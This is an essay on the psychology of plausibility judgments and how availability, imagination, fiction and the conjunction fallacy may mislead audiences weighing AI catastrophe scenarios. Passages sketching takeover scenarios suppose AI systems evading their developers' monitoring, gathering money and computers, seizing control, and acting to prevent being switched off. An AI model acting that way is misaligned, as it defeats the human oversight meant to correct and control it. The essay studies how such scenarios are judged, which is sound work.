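# Why plausibility judgments may mislead audiences assessing AI catastrophe scenarios

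## What plausibility means and how people judge it

A scenario describes how a future could unfold, from a starting point through a series of events to an outcome. Governments and companies write scenarios to prepare for futures they cannot forecast, and researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) write them to show how AI could cause a catastrophe. People who hear such a scenario usually ask whether it sounds plausible before they ask how probable it is. Their answer is a plausibility judgment, which is a judgment about whether the scenario could credibly happen. Most people make it without estimating a numerical probability.

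Plausibility judgments matter because people rarely reconsider a scenario that sounds silly. Audiences may also believe a vivid story too readily or dismiss a strange one that is sound. Psychologists have studied closely how people make these judgments, but mostly with stories about everyday events, such as a bottle breaking or a dress tearing. Risk analysts and legal scholars still disagree about what "plausible" means.

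### Possible, probable and plausible

Suppose a colleague has not turned up for a nine o'clock meeting. It is possible that she moved to Peru overnight, since nothing strictly rules it out. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an event is, and probabilities must follow rules. If the probability that her train broke down is 0.2, the probability that her train broke down and her phone died cannot be higher than 0.2. Judgments of plausibility need not follow such rules. Her colleagues may well find the breakdown and the dead phone together a more plausible account than the breakdown alone, because the dead phone explains why she has not called. They may also find two rival accounts plausible at once, such as the train and a missed alarm, though two accounts that exclude each other cannot both have a probability above one half.

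Most AI catastrophe scenarios belong to one of three kinds. In a takeover scenario, AI systems seize power that humans cannot recover. The systems might evade their developers' monitoring, gather money and computers, and take control of things that people depend on.

In a misuse scenario, people use AI to cause mass harm. A small group might use a model to help make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and the AI does more or less what they ask.

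In a gradual disempowerment scenario, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without anyone seizing power.

### Four uses of one word

In *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019), Urueña reports that writers on scenarios treat plausibility as a necessary test but do not agree on what it means or how to apply it. The term has at least four current uses.

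In *A Model of Plausibility*, the cognitive scientists Connell and Keane (2006) treat plausibility as how well a scenario fits what a person already knows. For example, it is plausible that a balloon would burst after landing on a pin, because people are familiar with sharp objects and bursting balloons, but much less plausible that it would melt.

Risk analysts tend to want a definition of plausibility that is closer to a measurement. *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviews the risk analysis literature and concludes that plausibility should express both a likelihood and a judgment on the knowledge behind it. It recommends stating the two separately, with an imprecise probability, such as a range, for the likelihood and an explicit rating for the strength of the knowledge. An analyst could then distinguish a scenario that is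 fairly likely on thin evidence from one that is unlikely on good evidence.

Other people call a scenario plausible when someone can state a causal pathway, a chain in which each event brings about the next. In *The Knowledge-Fitting Theory of Plausibility*, an early version of their account, Connell and Keane (2003) proposed that people use roughly this test when they have to give only a yes or no, accepting a scenario if they can connect its events.

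The remaining use of "plausible" requires evidence. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) offers a set of indications for checking scenarios and tries them out on futures for Phoenix, Arizona. It reserves "sufficient plausibility" for scenarios with enough evidence to count as "occurrable". AI developers and reviewers of scientific evidence apply working versions of both the pathway test and the evidence test.

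People can disagree about whether a scenario is plausible even when they agree on how likely it is. Suppose two officials hear the same AI takeover scenario. One calls it plausible because she can follow each step to the next, while the other calls it implausible because nothing like it has ever happened. If asked for a probability, both might say 2%. Two officials can also agree that a scenario is plausible when one means that it is barely conceivable and the other means that it will more likely than not occur. This second case is probably worse, because nobody notices the disagreement.

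The ambiguity of "plausible" is an acute problem in law, because courts decide cases on plausibility. Dahlman (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, found twelve meanings of the word in writing about legal evidence. He admits that he uses it uneasily himself because "I do not know what exactly I mean by it", and wonders whether he has in mind a probability of 10–25%, about 50%, or 75–90%. He then defines each meaning as a statement about the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. "Plausible" may mean merely possible, with a probability above zero. It may mean that the probability is clearly above zero but under one half, or above one half but well short of certainty. It may mean only that the hypothesis is more probable than every alternative under consideration, which can be true of a rather improbable hypothesis if its rivals are even less probable. With other variants,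 the speaker signals that they have so far relied on general background knowledge, or that more evidence could easily overturn the assessment.

Lawyers who call a hypothesis a "plausible explanation" often mean, according to Dahlman, that P(E|H) is close to 1. In this sense, plausibility is about how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, rather than how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. Dahlman's example is a murdered woman with her husband's DNA on her clothes. One would expect to find the DNA whether or not the husband was guilty, since he lived with her. Both hypotheses are therefore plausible in this sense, and the DNA gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who calls takeover a plausible explanation of an AI system's lie in a test should likewise tell the audience whether a merely badly trained system would have lied too.

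Dahlman offers his definitions as a rebuttal to the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who hold that plausibility cannot be reduced to probability. Allen is willing to leave it "an undefined primitive". Dahlman has the stronger case about meaning, because each of his probabilistic definitions gives a careful speaker something definite to say. But a definition of what people could mean is not evidence of how they judge plausibility, and the leading psychological model of that process contains no probabilities.

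Writers on scenario planning, the practice of preparing for several different futures at once, have also debated whether to use plausibility or probability. Many prefer plausibility because they think probability ties people too closely to past frequencies. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, would rather combine the two than treat them as rivals. The two may differ less in practice than either side supposes. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked one group for extreme values that were still "probable" and another for extreme values that were still "plausible", and the groups gave much the same answers.

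### How a listener reaches a verdict

Connell and Keane divide the judgment into two stages, comprehension and assessment. During comprehension, the listener builds a mental picture of the events and fills in the links between them. For example, a person told that a bottle fell off a shelf and smashed infers that the fall caused the smashing, because they know that bottles are often fragile, shelves are some way off the ground, and fragile things break when they hit floors. During assessment, the listener checks how well this picture fits with prior knowledge.

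The fit depends on corroboration, complexity and conjecture. Corroboration is the number of separate pieces of knowledge that support the link, complexity is the length of the explanation the link requires, and conjecture is how much the listener has to invent that the story never mentioned. A story in which a bottle falls and melts does badly on all three. A listener can explain the melting by supposing that the bottle landed on a metal floor heated like an oven, but the explanation is long, the floor is a guess, and hardly anyone knows anything that supports it.

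Connell and Keane turned this theory into a computer program, the Plausibility Analysis Model. It reads two sentences and checks them against a store of common-sense conditions, such as the condition that only animals can see. It then lists every path that could have led to the second event. For example, in "The pack saw the fox. The hounds growled," the hounds may have growled because they were hunting the fox, since dogs are predators and foxes are prey. They may also have been in pain, or growling at some other creature. That last path requires a creature that isn't in the sentences, so the program marks it as hypothetical.

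From the list the program takes a rating between 0 and 10. The formula appears in slightly different versions. The one that Connell and Keane (2005), in *Broadening Plausibility*, give is

rating = 10 × (1 − (1 − 1/(L + 1)) / (P + 1 − H))²

where P is the number of paths, L is their average length (how many conditions each must meet) and H is the share of them that are hypothetical, from 0 to 1. The expression 1 − 1/(L + 1) is a penalty for complexity. It starts at one half when the average path has a single condition and creeps towards 1 as explanations get longer. Dividing it by P + 1 − H shrinks the penalty when there are many paths, and shrinks it less when the paths rest on guesses.

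Hypothetical paths greatly lower a story's plausibility score when it has only one path, but barely lower it when the story has many. Suppose the average path has three conditions. A story with one path scores 3.9, or 0.6 if that path is hypothetical. A story with ten paths scores 8.7, or 8.6 if all ten are hypothetical.

The human ratings behind the model come from Connell and Keane (2004). They asked forty volunteers at University College Dublin to rate the plausibility of pairs of sentences from 0 ("not at all plausible") to 10. The first sentence of a pair stayed the same while the second changed, so that the link between them was a cause, an attribute of the object, a sequence in time, or nothing obvious. The table compares the volunteers' average ratings with those the program later produced and gives an example of each link.

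| Link between the events | After "The dress snagged on a nail" | People's average | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The silk ripped | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Attribute | The silk was priceless | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Time | The silk glittered | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| None obvious | The silk shrank | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The low rating for events that merely follow each other may still be too high. Four independent raters checked whether each pair had the link the experimenters intended, and 72 of the 96 pairs passed. When the other 24 were excluded, the average rating for events linked only in time fell from 4.2 to 3.1, which suggests that some volunteers had supplied causes of their own.

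A second experiment tested whether events seem more plausible when they are described in words that often appear together. "Growled", for example, appears near words like "pack" and "fox" more often than "snarled" does. An earlier study of phrases such as "strong tea" and "powerful tea" had found that familiar pairings sound more plausible. Connell and Keane found no reliable effect of this kind for whole events, and the slight difference in the averages was in the opposite direction. People seem to have judged the events rather than the wording, at least when instructed to.

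Across 60 sentence pairs, the program's ratings correlated with people's at .776, and so accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's ratings. That is a good result for such a simple program. To avoid inflating the correlation, Connell and Keane wrote the program's knowledge base without reference to the test sentences and did not adjust it afterwards to fit the data.

How much each ingredient matters is less certain. In the 2005 analysis, guesswork contributed least to the ratings. The 2006 analysis replaced the hypothetical share with the number of paths free of guesswork, and that number contributed most. Both versions match the human ratings equally well, so sixty pairs of sentences are not enough to decide between them. In both versions, length and guesswork matter less as the number of paths rises.

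Another limit is that the program pools the paths a whole group of people might think of, whereas a single listener has only those that occur to her. Connell and Keane also tested it on two-sentence descriptions of household events. They see no obstacle in principle to using it on longer stories, but a ten-page account of an AI catastrophe is very different from two sentences about a snagged dress.

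With that caution, the model could explain why audiences might respond differently to the three kinds of AI scenario. Listeners already know of terrorists, hackers and laboratory accidents, which give a misuse story plenty of support. A takeover story requires them to assume an actor they have probably never dealt with, a capable machine pursuing its own ends, so nearly every path to the outcome looks hypothetical. Gradual disempowerment consists of familiar steps, such as a firm automating a department or an office relying on software for its decisions, but it needs a great many of them, and that length makes it seem less plausible. These differences do not show which scenario is most likely.

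### What listeners bring with them

Studies of longer and more serious material also suggest that people judge plausibility using prior knowledge. Lombardi and colleagues, quoted by Derbyshire and colleagues, describe people as weighing the "relative potential truthfulness of incoming information" against their existing picture of the matter. That picture can include theories and gut feelings about how things work, as well as facts. So two listeners with different beliefs about what computers can do can honestly reach different verdicts on the same AI scenario.

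Listeners who cannot check a claim have to judge the person or institution making it, and their own feelings and motives may affect their conclusion. This must happen constantly with claims about AI, since few members of the public can assess for themselves whether a system could evade its developers' monitoring.

In *Developing a theory of plausibility in scenario building* (2019), Walton and colleagues used a case study with stakeholders to examine how people who build scenarios for practical use judge plausibility. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, the participants judged a scenario by "what has gone on before" and explicitly referred to their own past experience. This matters because scenario planning exists largely to free people from the assumption that the future will resemble the past. One case study cannot show how common the habit is, but Connell and Keane's account would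 predict it.

How a scenario was made also seems to affect how plausible people find it. In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, Schmidt-Scheele (2020) drew hypotheses from the philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, and tested the main ones in an experiment with quantitative and qualitative parts. She used the results to build a map of plausibility indicators that explains how people's assessments vary between scenario methods. Some of that variation may be reasonable, because a method that forces scenario writers to check their assumptions gives users a reason to trust the result. That reason doesn't justify judgments based only on presentation, such as whether a scenario uses charts or prose.

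### When a judgment is misled

Many things influence people's plausibility judgments, and most are harmless. An influence misleads when it changes the judgment but has no bearing on whether the event will happen. Relevant influences include a new experiment, a precedent, the discovery that one step of a scenario cannot follow from the step before it, and a speaker's record of accurate forecasts. A speaker's fame is relevant only to the extent that she earned it by being right. Relying on prior belief is legitimate to the extent that it sums up relevant experience.

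*Making the Implausible Plausible* (Connell, 2004) provides the clearest demonstration of a misled judgment. Connell shuffled twenty pairs of causally linked events to produce stories such as "The teacher misspelled a word. The vase smashed." Thirty-six students then said whether they found each story plausible. A third of them simply answered, a third had to write down how much time passed between the two events, and a third had to write down why the second event happened. Connell set aside three stories that nearly everyone accepted from the start. Of the remaining seventeen, students who simply answered accepted 31%, those who had given a time accepted 42%, and those who had given a cause accepted 65%.

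Acceptance more than doubled when people made up their own explanations (perhaps the teacher stepped back to look at the misspelled word and bumped into the vase), even though nobody had given them any evidence. Connell attributes the low figure to "cognitive laziness," meaning that people do not look for a connection unless something makes them.

The students' judgments are not reliable guides to what will happen. The same seventeen stories cannot deserve both 31% and 65%, so either the students who simply answered were too harsh or those who explained were too generous, and the two groups differed in the question they were asked. Those who explained had arguably learned something real, because they looked for a route and found one, and a story with a route is plausible in the pathway sense. Whether their answers were justified therefore depends on which sense of the word is meant. They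 may also have felt some obligation to stand by an explanation they had just written down.

Explaining a story made it only moderately plausible. When Connell repeated the exercise with thirty-six other students and a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating rose from 3.5 without any prompt to 5.0 for those who gave a time and 5.2 for those who gave a cause. Straightforward causal stories had scored 7.8 in the earlier work with Keane. Giving a cause had a large advantage over giving a time when students could only say yes or no, but that advantage almost disappeared on the scale. With twelve students in each group, this contrast is weak evidence, but it fits the early proposal that people giving a yes-or-no verdict check little beyond whether the events connect. An official who has to decide only whether a scenario stays on the list may be easier to sway with a causal story than one who has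 to say how plausible it is.

Fit with prior knowledge is still usually an excellent guide to whether a claim is true, because events often follow familiar patterns. Dropped bottles do smash, and a person who dismisses a claim that one melted instead will be right on practically every occasion in her life. Judging claims this way also takes almost no effort, which matters to anyone who hears dozens of them in a day.

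Judging plausibility by past experience fails mainly where the past is a poor guide. Connell notes that a bottle could roll off a shelf and melt on the floor if the house were on fire. Someone who did not know about the fire would reject the story based on a lifetime of accurate memories of bottles and floors, and would be wrong because the conditions behind those memories no longer held. Derbyshire and colleagues argue more generally that plausibility confines people to present knowledge and existing assumptions, and so hides the extreme outcomes that present knowledge does not cover. Much of the dispute over AI catastrophe is in effect about whether past conditions still hold, and a listener's sense of what usually happens cannot settle that.

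Being misled is also different from being wrong, because it depends on how a person reaches a judgment. A listener who rejects an AI takeover scenario because the speaker stammers has been misled, even if no takeover happens. But a listener who weighs the best available evidence and accepts the scenario has not been misled, even if that evidence turns out to have supported the wrong conclusion.

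## How ease of recall and imagination changes judged likelihood

A listener can check a scenario only against what comes to mind as she listens. People treat how easily an event comes to mind as a sign of how likely it is. Someone who quickly remembers three plane crashes may conclude that crashes are common, although she remembers them because they were on the news for weeks.

### From ease to likelihood

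*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) gave its name to the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, a person estimating the divorce rate in her town thinks of divorced acquaintances and concludes that divorce is common if several names come quickly.

People can sense how easily examples will come to mind without finishing the search for them. Tversky and Kahneman gave volunteers seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of other categories they could name in two minutes. Across sixteen categories, the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually produced.

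People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. This shortcut, called availability, usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first letter for most of them. The proposed reason is that people can think of words that begin with K much more easily than words with K as the third letter.

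The result is slightly less damning than it looks, because the five consonants tested came from the only eight that are more common in third place than in first. Someone who applied the sound general rule that consonants are usually more common in first place would have made the same mistake without searching their memory.

When people have no examples to remember, they try to imagine the event instead. Kahneman and Tversky later used the term "simulation heuristic" for judging how likely an event is by how easily one can imagine it. The 1973 paper had already described the process as a form of availability. A person tries to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. She considers the event probable if several stories come to mind or one is especially compelling, and impossible or very unlikely if she can't think of a reasonable one. A chapter in the *Blackwell Handbook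 of Judgment and Decision Making* suggests that the two psychologists benefited from this habit, because readers could easily imagine the problems they set.

One of Tversky and Kahneman's puzzles shows how imagination can mislead even when there is a correct answer. Volunteers saw two grids, one with three rows of eight marks and the other with nine rows of two. A path runs from top to bottom through one mark in each row. Of 54 people, 46 thought the grid with three rows had more paths, and the median guesses were 40 for that grid and 18 for the other. Both have 512 paths, since 8³ and 2⁹ are equal. Short paths are easier to picture than long ones, so people think there are more of them.

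Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that people imagine only the simplest stories, in which most things stay as they are. In a conflict, they may picture an opponent whose plans barely change in response to their own. Tversky and Kahneman called this the "fallacy of initiative" and illustrated it with a mediocre chess player who discovers new possibilities when he switches sides. This was only a hypothesis, but if it is right, someone who says humans could stop an AI takeover by switching the system off may be picturing a system that does nothing to prevent it.

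The ease of recalling examples can even affect judgments more than the number recalled. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) asked people to recall either four or twelve events from their childhood. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence that their memory was good, but they were more likely to conclude that they had forgotten large parts of their childhood, because recalling twelve events was hard. The effect shrank when the researchers led people to blame the difficulty on the task.

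The psychologist Schwarz describes a similar result for heart disease. People asked to list many things they do that raise their risk may judge that risk to be lower than people asked to list only a few do. A speaker who asks an audience to think of ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe may therefore persuade fewer people than one who asks for three.

### Newspapers and causes of death

The best-known evidence on how people judge the likelihood of real dangers comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They recruited 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a group they considered among the best-informed citizens of Eugene, Oregon. Each person saw 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death and said which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

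Disease killed about 15.4 times as many Americans as accidents did. The students' average estimate was 1.62 times, and the League members' was 11.6 times. Only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members knew that strokes killed more people than all accidents combined.

In a later experiment, other students estimated the number of deaths directly. The table gives the average estimates of 39 students who had been told that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year. It also shows how often each cause of death appeared in a survey of a local newspaper.

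| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Students' estimate | Newspaper count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

The students generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, so news coverage alone cannot explain the low figure for stroke. Homicide and diabetes make a fairer comparison. Diabetes killed about twice as many people as homicide, but the students thought homicide killed four times as many. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes a follow-up study in which people's errors correlated at .85 and .89 with selective reporting in two newspapers.

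These correlations do not prove that ease of recall caused the errors. A reader who counted every death in her newspaper would also have concluded that homicide killed far more people than diabetes, because she trusted a biased sample. Lichtenstein and colleagues allow for both explanations. They also mention laboratory studies with the opposite result, in which people judged concrete, easily imagined words to be less frequent than equally common abstract ones. Despite their errors, the students' estimates followed the true death rates more closely than the newspaper's coverage did.

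Warning people about this bias did not make them more accurate. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that memorable and well-publicised deaths tend to seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this affect their answers. Of 31 pairs of causes of death, the warned students were the most accurate group on 10, an unwarned group on 12 and the original students on 9. The researchers did not tell the warned students which answers were wrong or by how much, so the students may not have known what to correct. An audience that hears a general warning about vivid AI stories would have the same problem.

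### When imagining raises belief and when it lowers it

Experiments on imagination come closer to the experience of hearing a scenario. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Ford winning.

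In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. This suggests that the effect of imagining an outcome depends on the question asked.

Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Connell found that people accept odd stories more readily after inventing a cause for them. Given Carroll's result, some of that increase may have come from picturing the events rather than working out why they happened.

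Hirt and Markman write that people who imagine or explain a hypothetical outcome consistently come to see it as more likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 study) describes earlier experiments in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested then believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

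All of these events are easy to picture. To test one that was not, Sherman and colleagues told people about an invented disease, in an experiment that the security expert Bruce Schneier describes in his essay *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)*. One group read that the symptoms were muscle aches, low energy and frequent headaches. The other read that they were a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Half of each group only read the description before judging how likely they were to catch the disease. The other half also tried to imagine a three-week period in which they had it.

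Imagining the easy symptoms made the disease seem more likely, as in the earlier experiments, but imagining the difficult symptoms made it seem less likely than it did to people who only read the same description. The symptoms alone therefore cannot explain the drop. People who struggled to imagine them seem to have taken that difficulty as evidence that they would not get the disease.

Much of the language of AI catastrophe is, like the inflamed liver in the experiment, harder to imagine than a headache. Few people can picture "misaligned objectives" or "loss of human oversight", and a speaker who urges an audience to imagine them may leave it more sceptical than before. A misuse scenario in which someone releases a pathogen is much easier to picture. The experiment was about a personal illness, though, and people may not judge dangers to a whole society in the same way.

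Imagination also affects some people more than others. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* lists a COVID-19 study in which imagining a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of transmission selectively in older adults. Asking people to imagine an event often makes it seem more likely, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the event and the audience.

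### Good stories and science fiction

Films and novels supply details that people would otherwise have to imagine themselves. Tversky and Kahneman thought many of their readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they saw a film about one, but they did not test this.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applied this idea to human extinction. If films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are "plausible and realistic", then scenarios that make good stories will seem more familiar, and people will overestimate their likelihood. Bostrom called this the good-story bias. A film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no successor, would not be very entertaining, so hardly anyone has seen one. People may dismiss that future as far-fetched even if it is much more probable than one in which human heroes defeat an army of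 robots. Bostrom advised anyone who suspects this bias to give more credence to boring scenarios and less to dramatic ones.

He was careful about how much he claimed. He begins the argument with "suppose" and puts it under the heading "Psychological biases?". He calls the evidence on how people misjudge risk "ambiguous". Many researchers believe the public overestimates well-publicised dangers, but he also cites a study that found the data consistent with mostly rational estimates by people who cannot keep exact figures in mind. He adds that even firm evidence about personal risks might not apply to human extinction.

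If the bias exists, it should affect different versions of the same AI scenario differently. A war against robots makes a better film than a takeover that succeeds before anyone notices, because the heroes can fight back. Bostrom considers a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability extremely unlikely, but audiences may find it the easiest version to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that one compelling scenario makes it harder to think of alternatives, so imagining a robot war could also keep audiences from thinking of the other versions. Gradual disempowerment has no villain or decisive battle, so fiction probably does little to make it familiar.

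Resemblance to fiction can also count against a scenario. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) criticises predictions about advanced AI partly by tracing them to science fiction, which he argues cannot provide valid forecasts because it is drama made for popular consumption. He describes Bostrom's work as full of "science-fictional tropes". Grba also makes objections that bear on whether a takeover could happen. For example, he sees no reason to believe that software built to pursue a fixed goal would adopt domination as its purpose. That objection deserves an answer. The resemblance to science fiction is a much weaker point. It may explain where an idea came from, but it cannot show that the idea is wrong, since novelists also wrote about journeys to the Moon long before anyone went there.

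Bostrom and Grba agree that fiction influences what people expect from AI, and Grba thinks it influences scientists and engineers too. They draw nearly opposite lessons from this, and neither measured how a film or novel changes an audience's beliefs. The closest evidence comes from experiments on imagination, which found that people usually judge an outcome more likely after picturing it. This favours Bostrom's side, but the experiments used elections and football seasons, so they don't show whether the effect holds for scenarios that people might dismiss as science fiction.

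Both effects could be real. In the experiment on childhood memories, difficulty in recalling them mattered less once people had another explanation for it. Someone who realises she can picture a robot uprising only because she has seen one in films also has another explanation for why it comes to mind easily, and is right to give the picture little weight. She overcorrects if she then considers an uprising less likely than she would have without seeing the films. A direct test would compare people who had and had not watched a film about AI, asking them separately how likely a takeover is and how silly it sounds.

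### Catastrophes without precedent

No one can remember an AI catastrophe, and Yudkowsky argues that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He compares this to how people on flood plains think about floods. In a 1962 study that Tversky and Kahneman also quote, the geographer Robert Kates found that residents seemed to treat recent floods as the worst they needed to worry about. Dams can make this worse. They prevent small floods, which gives people a false sense of security, and a large flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss goes up.

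People whose only experience of AI failure is a chatbot's wrong answers may assume that failures do not get much worse. Before the first AI catastrophe, nobody can remember one, whether the yearly chance is one in ten or one in a million. Someone who judges likelihood by recall will therefore consider a catastrophe unlikely in either case.

A lack of precedent is evidence that an event is rare, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated. If an event has the same probability p each year, independently of other years, the probability of n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose one person thinks the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 10% and another thinks it is 0.1%. The probability of twenty years without a catastrophe is about 12% under the first estimate and 98% under the second. Twenty such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of about eight, while a single year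 would favour it by a factor of only 1.1.

Only the years in which a catastrophe could have happened count as evidence about its likelihood. A century without an AI takeover is almost no evidence of safety if systems capable of one have existed for only a year, or do not exist yet. Bostrom makes a similar distinction between natural and man-made risks. Humanity's survival of natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years is less reassuring than it might seem, because people are now doing things that have never been done on Earth before.

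Bostrom also points out that even a long record of survival can mislead. If natural disasters destroyed life on most planets like Earth, observers would remain only on the planets that escaped, and they too would find no such disaster in their past. He considers it an open question how much this should weaken people's confidence in the record. The problem arises only with catastrophes that leave nobody to remember them. If someone had used AI to kill a million people, billions of others would know about it. The absence of such an attack is therefore ordinary evidence about the risk of misuse, but only for the period in which AI could have helped with one.

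When a type of catastrophe has no precedent, smaller events can sometimes help people estimate its likelihood. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate how often large ones occur. Minor AI failures could be used in the same way only if AI catastrophes would have similar causes, and people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about whether they would.

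## How coherence and detail make a story more convincing

Adding a condition to a claim can never make it more probable, but people often judge a longer account more probable than a shorter version of it, especially when its parts fit together. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. It can mislead readers of scenarios because writers make scenarios convincing by adding causes, motives and details, each of which is a further condition.

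### The Linda problem

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a fictional woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, clever and outspoken, and as a philosophy student she had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. The students chose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

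Tversky and Kahneman attribute this error to representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match even though it describes fewer women. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule that a combination can't be more likely than either of its parts.

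The researchers then tried what they call "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people notice the problem. They changed the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was a feminist, and 57% still rated the conjunction higher. When participants were offered $10 if the statement they picked was true, 56% bet on the conjunction. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. One student who accepted the rule afterwards said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

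Expertise did not help much either. Practising physicians ranked various patients' possible symptoms by likelihood, and on average 91% broke the rule. For example, shortness of breath is typical after a blood clot in the lung and partial paralysis is very unusual, yet physicians tended to rank the two together as more likely than the paralysis alone.

### Why a stated cause raises belief

In a scenario, one event usually leads to the next, and this causal link can make a conjunction convincing even without a personality sketch. The Linda problem has no such link, since Linda's feminism does not cause her to work in a bank.

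In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The second group's average was more than three times as high. The table shows this result and two similar ones as geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

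| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet diplomatic break: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and the break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Sharp rise in oil prices and the fall: 0.36% |
| Students | North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

The probability of a conjunction is the probability of the first event multiplied by the probability of the second given the first:

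P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion of Poland a 1% chance, and a diplomatic break a 40% chance if the invasion happens. The probability of both is then 0.4%. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people find it more natural to think about how likely the break would be after an invasion. That probability is high, so it raises their estimate of the whole story even though the invasion itself is unlikely.

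A question about heart attacks shows that a link between two facts can make their combination seem more probable. Asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% of students wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers instead asked about two unrelated men, one who had had a heart attack and one who was over 55, the error rate fell to 29%, although each fact on its own was as likely as before.

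Adding a motive has much the same effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several things the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that option also said he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. The longer version is less probable because it leaves out murders committed for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises belief most when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and is one the listener would not have thought of unprompted.

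That last condition suggests another reading of the Poland result. No forecaster contradicted herself, because each saw only one version. Those who judged the break alone may not have thought of Poland. Suppose the break had a 0.4% chance of happening through an invasion and a 0.1% chance of happening in any other way. A group told about Poland would correctly answer about 0.4%, but a group that overlooked it would answer about 0.1% when the correct answer was 0.5%. We cannot tell from the two averages whether the story raised one estimate or overlooking Poland lowered the other. This explanation does not work for Linda, because the students saw both statements together.

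### The dispute over "probable"

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer think many people who fail the Linda problem are answering a different question from the one the experimenters intended. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), they gave the problem to eighteen students in Munich and asked them to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary participant who did not speak fluent German. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility".

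A student may reasonably take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant, and Linda's life story would not be relevant if the experimenter wanted only a comparison between a group and part of that group. A student who understands the question this way can rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" without making a mistake in reasoning.

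The error largely disappears when people estimate how many women fit each description. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of the 20 students in one test, and only 3 of 23 in another, estimated more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had already cut errors on the heart attack question from 65% to 25% by asking for a count out of 100 men instead of a percentage. They thought counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other.

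Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested whether the picture of a group or the word "probability" made the difference. When they kept the 200 women but said that Linda had been picked from them at random, and asked for a "probability", 67% of participants broke the rule. When they asked how many women fitted each description without giving the total, only 16% did. The word "probability" therefore seems to matter a great deal.

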